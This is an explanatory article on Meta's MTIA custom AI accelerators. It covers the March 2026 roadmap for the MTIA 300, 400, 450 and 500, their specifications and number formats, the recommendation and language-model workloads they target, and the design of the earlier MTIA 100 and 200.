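# Meta's MTIA 300, 400, 450 and 500 custom AI chips

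## What Meta announced in March 2026

The Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA) is a family of AI chips that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, develops for its own data centres. On 11 March 2026, the company announced four new generations: MTIA 300, 400, 450 and 500. One was already in use at the time, and Meta plans to have all four in service by the end of 2027.

An accelerator is a processor with most of its circuits devoted to the arithmetic of AI models, mainly multiplying large grids of numbers. A server's ordinary processor, the CPU, sends this arithmetic to the accelerator. Nvidia's and AMD's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known accelerators. Training uses data to set a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Inference runs the trained model to answer a request. Meta trains and runs recommendation models, which score posts, videos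 and advertisements for each user, and generative models, which produce text or images from a prompt. It calls the recommendation work "ranking and recommendation", or R&R.

Meta gave the technical details in *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026), a post by Yee Jiun Song, its vice-president of engineering, and four colleagues. The MTIA 300 was in production, training recommendation models. Meta had finished testing the MTIA 400 in its laboratories and was "on the path" to deploying it. It planned mass deployment of the MTIA 450 for early 2027. The post gave only the year 2027 for the MTIA 500, but Song told Bloomberg it would come six months after the MTIA 450, according to Griffin and Ludlow's *Meta preparing to deploy four new homegrown chips to handle AI*.

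Tom's Hardware's *Meta reveals four new MTIA chips built for AI inference* said the MTIA 400 was still in lab testing, while The Decoder's *Meta unveils four generations of custom AI chips* said it was already rolling out to data centres. Meta's wording supports neither account, and The Decoder's was certainly premature, because Meta planned to start manufacturing in September, according to a later internal memo reported in The Standard's *Meta to put AI chip into production in September*. In March, therefore, one of the four chips was in use, one had been tested and two were still in development.

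Outsiders had reason to doubt the programme at the time. Meta had just signed very large contracts for Nvidia and AMD chips, and in February The Information had reported that the company had scrapped its most advanced training chip, code-named Olympus, after design problems. A Meta spokesperson declined to comment on that report to Griffin and Ludlow. XPU.pub's *Meta Bares MTIA Roadmap, Accelerates NPU Development* (2026) interprets the announcement as a response to such speculation and acknowledges the site's own earlier scepticism about MTIA. In a shorter newsroom statement, Meta said it had deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips to run inference for ordinary posts and advertisements.

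### A custom chip and its makers

Nvidia has to design each GPU for many customers, who between them run every kind of model, while a custom chip serves one customer with a known list of jobs. "We can cut out things that we don't need," Song told Griffin and Ludlow, and the company saves money on whatever it leaves out. According to TechSpot, custom chips can be cheaper and more efficient on a fixed set of AI tasks but adapt less well to others.

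The difference is one of degree, because MTIA chips are programmable. Each chip consists mainly of a grid of repeated compute blocks called processing elements (PEs). Each PE contains two small general-purpose cores, along with fixed-function units for matrix multiplication and other common operations. The cores use RISC-V, an open instruction set that any company can use without a licence fee. Engineers can write new routines for a chip after it is made, but they cannot change the balance between its arithmetic, memory and network capacity.

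Song's team typically needs two years to take a chip from design to production. Griffin and Ludlow write that the process can cost billions of dollars and that custom chips usually pay off only when they are made in large numbers and heavily used. Meta can deploy chips in large numbers, but it has less control over whether the models of 2027 will resemble those its engineers had in mind when they settled on a design.

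Meta decides which models the chips must run and writes the software. Broadcom, an American chip company that does similar work for other hyperscalers (companies that run data centres at the largest scale), co-develops the chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the silicon. In April, when Meta and Broadcom extended their partnership, Meta (2026) listed Broadcom's part as chip design, advanced packaging and networking. Broadcom's role on each chip is less clear. Meta's technical post describes the whole family as the product of a close partnership. However, Cherney (2026), in *Meta unveils plans for batch of in-house AI chips*, reported for Reuters that Broadcom helps with some elements of the designs and that Song did not specify which chips.

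Each of the four chips combines several chiplets, small dies that share one package and work as one chip. The MTIA 300 has one compute chiplet and two network chiplets. The MTIA 400 has five chiplets, according to heise online's *Meta's AI accelerators to overtake Nvidia & Co. in 2027*: two for compute, two for the network and one that connects the accelerator to its host CPU. The MTIA 500 divides the compute among four smaller dies. Using chiplets lets Meta replace one and keep the rest, and have each made with the manufacturing process that suits it best. In August, at the processor design conference Hot Chips, Meta's engineers said that the MTIA 300's compute die is made with a 3-nanometre TSMC process and its input-output die with an older 5-nanometre one (ServeTheHome, *Meta’s MTIA Custom AI Silicon at Hot Chips 2026*, 2026).

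### The specification table

Meta published the specifications as an image. Zuhair's *Meta ‘Sprays Out’ Four MTIA AI Chips in Two Years* and The Decoder both transcribed it in full, and their figures agree. Tom's Hardware copied the entries for workload, power, memory and arithmetic, which also match.

| Chip | Workload focus | Module power (W) | HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | HBM capacity (GB) | MX4 (PFLOPS) | FP8/MX8 (PFLOPS) | BF16 (PFLOPS) | Scale-up domain (chips) | Scale-up bandwidth, one way (TB/s) | Scale-out bandwidth, one way (GB/s) |
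|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | R&R training | 800 | 6.1 | 216 | none listed | 1.2 | 0.6 | 16 | 1 | 200 |
| MTIA 400 | General | 1,200 | 9.2 | 288 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 72 | 1.2 | 100 |
| MTIA 450 | Generative AI inference | 1,400 | 18.4 | 288 | 21 | 7 | 3.5 | 72 | 1.2 | 100 |
| MTIA 500 | Generative AI inference | 1,700 | 27.6 | 384–512 | 30 | 10 | 5 | 72 | 1.2 | 100 |

The percentages in Meta's post are also consistent with its listed figures. Meta says memory bandwidth rises by 51% from the MTIA 300 to the MTIA 400, which matches the increase from 6.1 to 9.2 TB/s. It says MX4 performance rises by 75% and then by 43%, which fits the sequence 12, 21, 30. The Hot Chips talk repeated the main figures for the MTIA 400, except for memory bandwidth, which was 9.4 TB/s instead of the March table's 9.2.

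These are peak specifications, and for the MTIA 450 and 500 they are also plans. The March post contains no benchmark results for any of the four chips.

*Workload focus* is the job Meta optimised each chip for, though a chip can also do other jobs. For example, the table lists the MTIA 400 as general, but Meta expects to use it mainly for generative inference.

*Module power* is the thermal design power (TDP) of one accelerator module, which is the heat the cooling system must be able to remove when the chip is under heavy load, so it roughly indicates how much electricity the module draws. Seventy-two MTIA 400 modules total about 86 kilowatts and seventy-two MTIA 500 modules about 122 kilowatts, excluding the CPUs, switches and cooling.

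*High-bandwidth memory* (HBM) consists of stacks of memory dies beside the compute chiplets. Its capacity limits how much of a model one accelerator can hold, and its bandwidth, in terabytes per second (TB/s), is how fast data can move between the memory and the compute chiplets. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the chip has to fetch model parameters from memory again for each one. Meta therefore calls HBM bandwidth the most important factor in generative inference performance. At peak bandwidth, reading the full 288 GB once would take about 31 milliseconds on an MTIA 400 and about 16 on an MTIA 450. The MTIA 500's upper capacity is still uncertain. According to ServeTheHome's *Meta Outlines New MTIA Accelerator Roadmap for its Next-Gen AI Compute Mix*, reaching 512 GB depends on HBM development going as expected.

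The next three columns give arithmetic speed in *PFLOPS*, quadrillions (10<sup>15</sup>) of operations per second. A peak figure is the speed when every arithmetic unit is busy in every clock cycle. Real models run slower, often because the units are waiting for data.

A PFLOPS figure means little without its *number format*, the pattern of bits that represents a number. Shorter formats need smaller circuits and less memory traffic, but they are less precise. BF16 uses 16 bits per number and FP8 uses eight. MX8 and MX4 use eight and four bits, plus a scale factor shared by a block of numbers. *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning* (2023) defines a block as one scale X and k elements P<sub>1</sub> to P<sub>k</sub>, where the i-th number equals X × P<sub>i</sub>. The Open Compute Project, an industry body for open hardware designs, turned this into a specification written by staff from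 seven companies, including Meta. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026) explains that 32 elements in that specification share one 8-bit scale, a power of two between 2<sup>−127</sup> and 2<sup>127</sup>. An MX4 block therefore takes 32 × 4 + 8 = 136 bits, or 4.25 bits per number. Four bits provide only sixteen codes, and the scale adjusts the values they represent to the range of the block's numbers.

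The largest number in the announcement also depends on the format. Meta advertises a 25-fold increase in compute from the MTIA 300 to the MTIA 500, and discloses that this compares MX8 on the older chip with MX4 on the newer one. With the same format on both chips, whether MX8 or BF16, the increase is about 8.3-fold. The remaining factor of three comes from the move to four bits, which helps only if a model still gives good answers at that precision.

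The largest models do not fit on one accelerator, so many chips have to hold parts of the model and exchange results. SemiAnalysis' *Scale-up vs. scale-out networking* defines the scale-up network as the very fast one inside a tightly coupled system and the scale-out network as the one that joins such systems into a cluster, usually with much less bandwidth per chip. The scale-up domain is the group of accelerators on the fast network, which for MTIA is one rack. A single model can use the combined HBM of 72 MTIA 400 chips, about 20.7 terabytes. Meta's bandwidth figures count traffic in one direction, so they have to be doubled for comparison with figures from vendors that add both directions together.

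The MTIA 300 has the smallest domain and the fastest scale-out connection, because recommendation training spreads over many racks of only 16 chips. *MTIA 300* (Krishnamurthy and Bland, 2026) confirms up to 1 TB/s within the rack and 200 GB/s between racks, from twelve network ports of 100 GB/s each. But *HCCL* (Bland, Antunes and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the chip's communication software, describes an initial configuration with eight ports for scale-up, two for scale-out and two in reserve. Eight ports provide only 0.8 TB/s for scale-up, so the table appears to describe the chip with all twelve ports in use.

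Meta first added the computing power that generative models need, then focused mainly on the memory bandwidth to supply it with data. As the table shows, BF16 performance grows fivefold and memory bandwidth by half from the MTIA 300 to the MTIA 400. From the MTIA 400 to the MTIA 450, memory bandwidth doubles, while BF16 performance grows by only a sixth.

### Names and codenames

Two generations came before these four chips. Meta's research papers call the earlier generations MTIA 1 and MTIA 2i, and other texts call them v1 and v2. In the March post, Meta renamed them MTIA 100 and MTIA 200.

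The newer chips also have codenames, which Meta's post does not use. Griffin and Ludlow list them as Iris (MTIA 400), Arke (MTIA 450) and Astrid (MTIA 500). The codenames help in following the news, since the September memo about manufacturing, for example, concerned "Iris". Generation numbers are less reliable because sources start counting from different chips. The News International's *Meta to deploy custom Arke and Astrid AI chips in 2027* (2026) calls Arke the third generation, which is right if the count starts at the MTIA 300. Bland and colleagues start from the MTIA 100, which makes the MTIA 300 the third generation.

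### Three declared principles

Meta set out three principles for the programme. It will release a new chip about every six months, compared with the industry's usual one to two years. It will optimise the MTIA 450 and 500 first for inference, which means running generative models, with training as a further option. It will also build on standard software, above all PyTorch, the framework in which most AI developers write their models, so that the same model can run on GPUs and MTIA without a rewrite.

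Meta's six-month figure is the time between chip releases. Each chip still takes about two years to develop, so Meta has to work on several at once. "Inference first" does not describe the whole family, since Meta optimised the MTIA 300, the only new chip in production in March, for training recommendation models.

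## The work the chips do: recommendation and generative models

Each time a person opens Instagram, Meta has to choose a few ads from tens of millions within a fraction of a second. Its best models are too slow and need too much computation to run on every candidate, so models that need less computation first discard most of the ads, and more demanding models score the rest.

The first stage of recommendation is retrieval. Meta's retrieval engine for advertisements, Andromeda, cuts tens of millions of candidates to a few thousand (Meta, 2024). Retrieval for posts reduces millions of reels and photos to thousands in under 100 milliseconds, according to Meta's *SilverTorch* (2026). Ranking models then predict how the user will respond to each remaining item, such as by clicking on it or buying something.

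*Meta's Second Generation AI Chip* (Coburn, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lists typical production models for each stage, with ranking split into an early and a late part. The last column here is the paper's number of candidates multiplied by its figure for operations per candidate.

| Stage | Candidates | Model size (GB) | Operations per candidate (billions) | Operations in total (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
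| Retrieval | 1,000,000 | 50–100 | 0.001–0.01 | 1,000–10,000 |
| Early ranking | 10,000 | 100–300 | 0.01–0.1 | 100–1,000 |
| Late ranking | 100 | 100–300 | 0.2–2 | 20–200 |

A late-ranking model does about 200 times as much arithmetic per candidate as a retrieval model, but retrieval would do 50 times as much in total if it evaluated every candidate. Andromeda avoids this by arranging advertisements in a hierarchical index. If 10 million advertisements were split into 1,000 groups of 10,000, a model that scored the groups and then scored the advertisements in only the best ten would make 101,000 evaluations instead of 10 million. Meta trains the index and the retrieval model together, and reported that Andromeda raised recall (the share of relevant advertisements that retrieval finds) by 6%.

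The stages also place different demands on the hardware. Coburn and colleagues found that retrieval can be slowed by data transfers between the CPU and the accelerator, while early ranking is usually limited by memory bandwidth. Late ranking has few candidates, so Meta can do more computation on each.

### How a recommendation model computes a score

The classic design, which Meta calls a deep learning recommendation model, takes two kinds of input. Sparse features are identifiers, such as a post or page ID, and dense features are quantities, such as a person's age.

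A recommendation model might have to predict whether a user who follows three sports pages will click an advertisement for running shoes. The model uses the advertisement's ID to look up one row in an embedding table, a very large table with a list of numbers for each item. The row might hold 128 numbers, which training has adjusted to help predict clicks. The model uses the three page IDs to look up three rows in another table, and typically adds them into one list.

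The dense features pass through dense layers, each of which computes y = f(Wx + b), where x is the list of inputs, W is a grid of parameters, b is a list of parameters and f is a simple non-linear function. The model then combines the results with the embeddings, for instance by multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, which gives a large number when the lists point the same way. Further dense layers reduce the combined results to a single number z. To predict a click, the model usually then converts z into a probability with p = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>). A z of −4 means a 1.8% chance of a click.

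Nearly all the parameters are in the tables. One table with 100 million rows of 128 numbers has 12.8 billion parameters, as many as about 760 dense layers with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs each. The model uses every parameter of a dense layer for every candidate, but a lookup reads only one row of a table, which is 256 bytes at 16 bits per number. The tables therefore need a lot of memory and very little arithmetic.

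Coburn and colleagues put embeddings at 90% of model size for the production models they listed. The share is higher in the Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM), Meta's largest advertising model. In its account of training GEM, Meta says the model has trillions of embedding parameters and billions of dense ones, but doesn't give exact counts. If GEM had two trillion embedding parameters and fewer than about 20 billion dense ones, embeddings would make up over 99% of the total.

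In a newer ranking model for advertisements, Meta sets each table's size by how often its feature occurs and removes unused rows (Meta, 2026). Tables that are too large lead to overfitting, in which the model memorises its training data. If they are too small, unrelated IDs have to share a row, which makes predictions worse. The model's embeddings still approached a terabyte, more than any single GPU could hold, so Meta spread them over several.

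### Why training needs so much communication

In training, the model makes predictions for a batch of past examples and compares them with what users did. It then computes a gradient for each parameter it used. The gradient is a number that indicates how to change the parameter to reduce the error. Meta divides each batch among many accelerators. It also divides the embedding tables because one chip cannot hold them all. The dense layers are often small enough for every chip to keep a copy.

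This arrangement requires the chips to exchange data at every step through collective operations, which involve all the chips at once. Four accelerators, A to D, are enough to illustrate these operations.

*AllToAll* sends a different piece of data from every chip to every other chip. Suppose chip A holds the table of users, B posts, C pages and D advertisers, and each chip has two examples from a batch of eight. B looks up the post embeddings for all eight, keeps the two for its own examples and sends two each to A, C and D. The other chips do the same with their tables, so each ends up with all the embeddings for its own two examples. After the predictions, a second AllToAll sends the gradients back to the chips that hold the corresponding table rows.

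*AllReduce* combines values from every chip and gives each chip the result. If the four chips compute gradients of 1, 2, 3 and 6 for the same dense parameter, each receives the sum, 12. All four then change the parameter by the same amount, so their copies of the dense layers stay identical.

*AllGather* collects one piece from each chip and gives every chip the full set. When the dense layers are too large to copy onto every chip, each chip stores a quarter of each layer, and an AllGather reassembles the layer just before the chips use it. For gradients, the matching operation is *ReduceScatter*, which adds up the values from all four chips but gives each chip only the sums for its own quarter.

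Waiting for these exchanges can waste much of the hardware's capacity. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FreeScale*, measured this at Meta on up to 256 Nvidia H100 GPUs. With standard software, the next step could not start until both AllToAll exchanges had finished, and the GPUs spent 277 milliseconds waiting for communication. Only 10–15% of the embedding rows for the next step depended on updates from the current one, so the team fetched the others early and cut the wait to 27 milliseconds.

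Uneven workloads caused a second delay. Users' histories ranged from a few entries to more than 21,000, so chips with short histories finished early and sat idle. Feng and colleagues used an AllGather to share the history lengths among all the chips, then redistributed the examples. This and a third change, which moved communication off the GPUs' compute cores, raised training throughput by up to about 33% without affecting the model's accuracy.

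Training GEM on several thousand GPUs runs into the same difficulties. Communication routines at times occupied about 24 of each GPU's compute cores and reduced efficiency by up to 15%, which helps explain why Meta gave the MTIA 300 separate message engines for collective communication. Even after doubling GEM's efficiency, Meta used only 20–25% of the GPUs' peak arithmetic throughput.

### How a language model produces an answer

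Generative inference puts a different load on the chips. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately.

For every token, attention computes three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. The output for the newest token is a weighted sum of the values of all tokens so far. The weight of token i is proportional to exp(q·k<sub>i</sub>/√d), where d is the length of the lists, so tokens whose keys match the query count most. The keys and values of earlier tokens never change, so the server stores them in a *key-value cache* instead of recomputing them.

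Inference has two phases. *Prefill* processes the whole prompt at once and fills the cache. *Decode* then produces the answer one token at a time, adding each new token's key and value to the cache.

Prefill is usually limited by how fast the chip can do arithmetic. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the chip can fetch a parameter from memory once and use it 1,000 times. In decode for a single user, it uses each parameter once per fetch, for one multiplication and one addition. A BF16 parameter takes two bytes, so decode performs about one operation per byte fetched. At its peak rates of 3 PFLOPS and 9.2 TB/s, the MTIA 400 can perform about 326 operations per byte, so its arithmetic units would be idle almost all the time during single-user decode, and memory bandwidth would limit the speed.

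Coburn and colleagues saw this difference when they ran Llama 2 7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, on the MTIA 200, which Meta had designed for recommendation inference. Prefill met its target of 600 milliseconds to the first token, but decode missed its target of 60 milliseconds for each further token. The team blamed the chip's memory bandwidth of 204.8 GB/s, and the model's size supports that explanation. At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up about 14 GB, so reading it once at that speed takes about 68 milliseconds, which is longer than the decode target.

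Serving many users together makes decode more efficient, because the chip can use each parameter for all of them before it fetches the next. But each user still needs a separate cache. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers with keys and values of 4,096 numbers each, so one token takes 2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about half a megabyte. A conversation of 4,000 tokens needs about 2.1 GB, and a hundred such conversations need 210 GB, fifteen times the size of the model. Newer models store fewer keys and values per token, but they accept much longer prompts. Memory capacity therefore limits how many users can share a chip, and the chip must reread all their caches for each round of new tokens.

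*Mixture-of-experts* models replace a layer's single feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. With 64 experts and four picks per token, a layer does a sixteenth of the arithmetic it would need to run them all, but all 64 have to stay in memory because the router may pick any of them for the next token. If the experts are on different accelerators, the chips send tokens to them with one AllToAll and return the results with another.

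The number of tokens being processed at once determines whether memory bandwidth or arithmetic limits such a layer. A batch of 64 tokens gives each of the 64 experts only four tokens on average, too few to make good use of the parameters fetched. With tens of thousands of tokens, arithmetic becomes the limit. Meta had this second case in mind for the MTIA 450 and presents the chip's extra MX4 performance as a way to speed up these layers.

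Prefill and decode place different demands on hardware, so operators can run them on separate groups of accelerators and send the cache from the prefill group to the decode group. Meta's software for MTIA supports this split, which lets operators tune each group for one phase but adds network traffic.

### Which chip for which work

The table rates each workload's needs by the reasoning above. The last column follows Meta's stated targets.

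| Workload | Compute | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth | Network | MTIA generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation inference | Low in retrieval, higher in late ranking | High, for embedding tables | Often the limit in early ranking | Low, unless tables span several chips | MTIA 100 and 200 |
| Recommendation training | High | Very high | High | Very high, often the limit | MTIA 300 |
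| Language-model prefill | Very high, usually the limit | High | Moderate | High if the model spans several chips | MTIA 400, 450 and 500 |
| Language-model decode | Low per token | High, for parameters and caches | Very high, usually the limit | High if the model spans several chips | MTIA 400, but above all 450 and 500 |
| Mixture-of-experts layers | High with large batches | Very high, for all experts | Very high with small batches | High, for AllToAll | MTIA 450 and 500 |
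| Language-model training | Very high | Very high | High | Very high | None as its first target |

These targets are not strict limits: Meta says the MTIA 400, 450 and 500 can handle all its workloads, including recommendation.

### What Meta runs on MTIA

Meta reported in March that it had hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips, which run recommendation inference for posts and advertisements. In 2025, recommendation models made up most of Meta's inference work, according to Coburn and colleagues. For language models such as Llama, Meta's March post mentions only tests on MTIA.

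Andromeda is the best-documented production system on the chips, but it is unclear when it began using them. In a 2024 post, Meta names both MTIA and Nvidia's Grace Hopper, which combines a CPU and a GPU, as Andromeda's hardware, but also says it designed the neural network for Grace Hopper and describes integration with MTIA as future work. In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li said the company had extended Andromeda that quarter to run on Nvidia, AMD and MTIA chips. That extension and changes to the model nearly tripled Andromeda's compute efficiency, though Li did not say how much of the gain came from the hardware.

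Meta has so far trained GEM on GPUs. Meta (2025) describes using thousands of them, and Li said Meta had doubled the number in the last quarter of 2025. GEM is mainly a teacher model: Meta transfers what it has learned to hundreds of smaller models that handle live requests, partly by training them to match its predictions. Li also said Meta would start training core recommendation models on MTIA in early 2026, but did not name the models.

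Meta has not disclosed which chips run each of those smaller models. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining MTIA* that the share of advertising decisions made on MTIA is therefore unknown. Chip counts are not enough to determine it either, because an MTIA 200 is much smaller than a GPU. Coburn and colleagues needed a server with 24 MTIA 200s to match a server with eight GPUs.

### Recommendation models that borrow from language models

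The division between recommendation and generative work is becoming less clear. Older recommendation models reduce a user's history to a few summary features, while newer ones process it as a sequence of events, much as a transformer processes words. HSTU, one such Meta design, needs 10 to 100 times as much computation per request as the most demanding earlier models. Coburn and colleagues listed a 2-terabyte HSTU ranking model that does 80 billion operations per request. The model has the large tables of a recommendation model and much of the arithmetic of a language model.

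Meta makes such models practical to run by processing a user's history once and sharing the result across all the advertisements being scored. If processing the history takes u units of computation and processing each advertisement takes a, scoring N advertisements this way takes u + Na units instead of N(u + a). The Adaptive Ranking Model, which Meta launched on Instagram in late 2025, uses this method. It has on the order of a trillion parameters and answers in about 100 milliseconds, and Meta says it runs on a multi-GPU system.

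Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) goes further and does most of the work before the user's request arrives. A large transformer processes thousands of the user's past actions and stores the resulting embeddings, which a smaller model combines with fresh data when the user opens the app. Meta found that prediction quality improved steadily with the logarithm of the computation used, as it does in language models. Meta therefore has a reason to keep making its recommendation models larger, and the large transformer has no strict time limit because it runs offline.

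Meta now also uses language models within its recommendation systems. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Li introduced the Meta Generative Recommender, which uses language models to predict the best advertisement for a person instead of scoring every possible one. Meta had put the first such model into its retrieval system for advertisements. A language model also processes every public reel and feed post on Instagram to label its topic and tone for the recommendation system. Li did not say which chips do this work, but it is generative inference, so by Meta's targets it would suit the MTIA 450 and 500 better than the chips Meta built for ranking.

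Recommendation and generative models use hardware differently, even when they share a design. Attention routines for language models are designed for long sequences of similar length. GEM's inputs vary widely in length, and padding them to equal length would waste up to half the computation. When Meta ran such routines on GEM's real data, one important step was 2.6 times slower than in synthetic benchmarks, and the company wrote its own versions for GPUs. A chip that runs language models well may therefore need new software to run recommendation models with similar designs equally well.

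## The first two generations, MTIA 100 and 200

In 2022, Meta cancelled the large-scale rollout of an inference chip it had designed and ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs instead. Reuters revealed this the following April in an investigation that Cyprus Mail published as *Inside Meta's scramble to catch up on AI* (2023). Two anonymous sources said that Meta had begun using the chip alongside ordinary CPUs, but by 2021 this combination was slower and less efficient than GPUs, which could also run more types of model. Meta declined to say whether it had abandoned a chip.

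Meta announced the MTIA 100 in May 2023. Accounts differ on whether this was the cancelled chip. Rijo writes that Meta scrapped "an earlier in-house chip", and Dataconomy also describes an earlier chip, which did badly in small-scale tests. The Star's *Meta announces AI training and inference chip project* (2023) covers the cancellation and the MTIA 100 without connecting them. Joshi, in *Meta AI Chip Targeted Recommenders*, treats them as the same chip and writes that Meta started developing it in 2020, planned to roll it out fully in 2022 and then decided not to use it widely.

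Joshi is very probably right. Paul, Nellis and Cherney (2024), in *Meta to deploy in-house custom chips this year to power AI drive*, wrote that the chip Meta's executives stopped in 2022 was the first iteration of the MTIA line. Levenstein, Iwasaki and Cherniavskii, in *Triton for MTIA*, a talk by Meta engineers, describe MTIA as "Meta's first in-house ML accelerator", so there was no earlier one. The dates also fit, though not perfectly. Patel and Wong (2023), in *Meta Custom Silicon*, read the markings on the chips in Meta's video and found that they were packaged in late August 2021. That was in time for a rollout in 2022, but it left only a few months in 2021 for the chip to fall short of expectations. Meta has never confirmed that the two chips are the same.

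Coburn and colleagues call the MTIA 100 experimental. Tom's Hardware's *Meta to deploy custom-designed Artemis AI processor alongside commercial GPUs* describes its successor, the MTIA 200, as the first that Meta would deploy commercially. Most of the hundreds of thousands of inference chips that Meta counted in March 2026 are therefore probably MTIA 200s.

Meta kept trying because it was not satisfied with GPUs either. It had moved recommendation inference from CPUs to Intel's NNP-I accelerators, then to GPUs when its models outgrew the Intel chips. According to The Next Platform, Coburn said at the MTIA 100's launch that GPUs were inefficient on Meta's real models even after a lot of software work.

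### Inside a processing element

Both chips have 64 processing elements in an eight-by-eight grid, connected by an on-chip network. Each PE contains the following parts.

| Part | Job |
|---|---|
| Two RISC-V cores | Run the program and issue commands; one can also process 64 bytes of data per instruction |
| Command processor | Tracks which commands are ready and starts them |
| Dot product engine | Multiplies matrices |
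| Reduction engine | Adds up partial results and passes them to a neighbouring PE or the SIMD engine |
| SIMD engine | Applies one operation to many numbers at once, including non-linear functions, which it approximates with lookup tables |
| Memory layout unit | Transposes, joins and reshapes blocks of data |
| Fabric interface | Moves data between the PE and the rest of the chip |
| Local memory | Holds the data in use: 128 KB on the MTIA 100, 384 KB on the MTIA 200 |

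The RISC-V cores do little of the arithmetic. They issue commands for whole blocks of data without waiting for the results. The other units execute them as their inputs arrive and coordinate through circular buffers in local memory.

A circular buffer is a stretch of memory that a program fills from start to end and then reuses from the start. *Triton for MTIA* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains that each buffer has a read pointer and a write pointer, which marks how far the data has arrived. If the dot product engine tries to read beyond the write pointer, the hardware makes it wait until the data is there. One unit can therefore fill the buffer while another empties it. If loading a block took 3 microseconds and multiplying it took 4, ten blocks would take 70 microseconds one step at a time, but 43 if the PE loaded each later block while multiplying the one before it.

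Suppose the MTIA 200 has to multiply two matrices of 2,048 by 2,048 numbers, at 16 bits per number. Each matrix takes up about 8 MB, far more than a PE can hold, so the PEs divide the result into tiles. A tile of 32 by 32 results needs 32 rows of the first matrix and 32 columns of the second, or 128 KB of each. A simple version of the calculation runs as follows:

1. The RISC-V cores issue the commands for the tile.
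2. The fabric interface copies pieces of the rows and columns into circular buffers. When several PEs need the same piece, the chip can read it once and broadcast it to all of them.
3. The dot product engine stores a block from one matrix and streams the other matrix past it. It performs 1,024 multiplications and as many additions per clock cycle.
4. The reduction engine adds each partial result to the running total. PEs can also share one sum. For (1, 2, 3, 4) · (5, 6, 7, 8), one PE could compute 1×5 + 2×6 = 17 and pass it to a neighbour, which adds 3×7 + 4×8 = 53 to get 70.
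5. The SIMD engine applies the layer's non-linear function, and the fabric interface writes the finished tile back to the chip's shared memory.

The full multiplication takes 17.2 billion operations, or 97 microseconds at the chip's peak speed. Coburn and colleagues reached over 92% of the peak on matrices of this size, so the multiplication would take at most about 106 microseconds. Their first programs were slower, especially on small matrices, because the cores could not issue commands fast enough. The MTIA 200 therefore has commands that each do more work. One adds up as many as 128 embedding rows, compared with 32 on the MTIA 100.

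### The two chips in figures

| | MTIA 100 | MTIA 200 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC process | 7 nm | 5 nm |
| Clock | 800 MHz | 1.35 GHz |
| Die area | 373 mm² | 421 mm² |
| Thermal design power (typical power) | 35 W (25 W) | 85 W (65 W) |
| INT8, trillion operations per second | 102.4 | 354 |
| FP16, trillion operations per second | 51.2 | 177 |
| Shared on-chip SRAM | 128 MB at 0.8 TB/s | 256 MB at 2.7 TB/s |
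| LPDDR5 memory | 32–64 GB at 176 GB/s | 64–128 GB at 204.8 GB/s |
| Chips per server | 12 | 24 |

INT8 is a format for 8-bit whole numbers, and FP16 is a 16-bit format like BF16. The power and memory figures come from Coburn and colleagues, and Meta's announcements differ slightly. *MTIA v1* (2023) lists 25 watts and up to 128 GB of memory for the MTIA 100, and Meta (2024) lists 90 watts for the MTIA 200.

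Meta tested the MTIA 100 on five recommendation models against the NNP-I and an unnamed GPU. By Meta's account, the chip did more work per watt than either rival on the low- and medium-complexity models, but Meta had not yet optimised it for the most complex one. Patel and Wong heard that the GPU came from Nvidia's older Ampere generation, and judged that the MTIA 100 would lose to newer Nvidia chips on most of these workloads.

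They also saw the MTIA 100 as a way to develop software, and it proved useful for that. The MTIA 200 could run code written for its predecessor, so Meta had live traffic on it within days. It went from first silicon to running production models in 16 data-centre regions in less than nine months. On four important models, the new chip was three times as fast as the old one. An MTIA 200 system had twice as many chips as an MTIA 100 system, six times the throughput and 1.5 times the performance per watt, so it must have drawn about four times the power.

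### Why large SRAM and cheap memory suited recommendation

SRAM is fast memory on the same die as the processing elements, where it takes up a lot of expensive silicon. LPDDR, the low-power memory found in laptops, is much cheaper than HBM but much slower. The MTIA 200's SRAM is 13 times as fast as its LPDDR.

This combination suits recommendation models. LPDDR has room for their embedding tables, and the dense layers are small enough that SRAM can hold most of the data the chip reuses. Coburn and colleagues found that SRAM could serve over 95% of memory accesses in the dense layers. Even for the embedding tables, where accesses are scattered, it served 40–60%, because the chip often reads the same rows again.

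If SRAM serves a share h of the data the chip reads (the hit rate), LPDDR has to supply the remaining 1 − h. With an LPDDR bandwidth of B, the chip can read at most B/(1 − h) in total. At h = 95%, this limit is about 4.1 TB/s, which is above the SRAM's 2.7 TB/s, so LPDDR does not slow the chip down. At h = 50%, the limit falls to 0.41 TB/s. The hit rate has to stay above about 92% for the SRAM to run at full speed.

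Performance drops sharply when a model no longer fits in the SRAM. Larger batches make matrix multiplication more efficient, but they also produce more intermediate results, which may not fit. Meta's software therefore tests different batch sizes for each model. It also divides the SRAM, in steps of 32 MB, between a cache that the hardware manages and a scratch area that the software controls.

The large SRAM matters more than the circular buffers in making LPDDR good enough. *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (2025), another Meta paper, credits the buffers, but they hide the delay of fetching data without increasing LPDDR's bandwidth.

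### The 44% cost result

Coburn and colleagues reported that the MTIA 200 reduced total cost of ownership by an average of 44% compared with GPUs for the models Meta had launched on the chip. This figure applies only to recommendation inference on the MTIA 200, though some articles attribute it to the MTIA 300.

Meta serves the same trained model on both kinds of hardware in the same regions and splits live user traffic between the two. It compares advertising revenue, speed, error rates and prediction accuracy. In these tests, the MTIA 200 met its response-time targets with comparable model quality.

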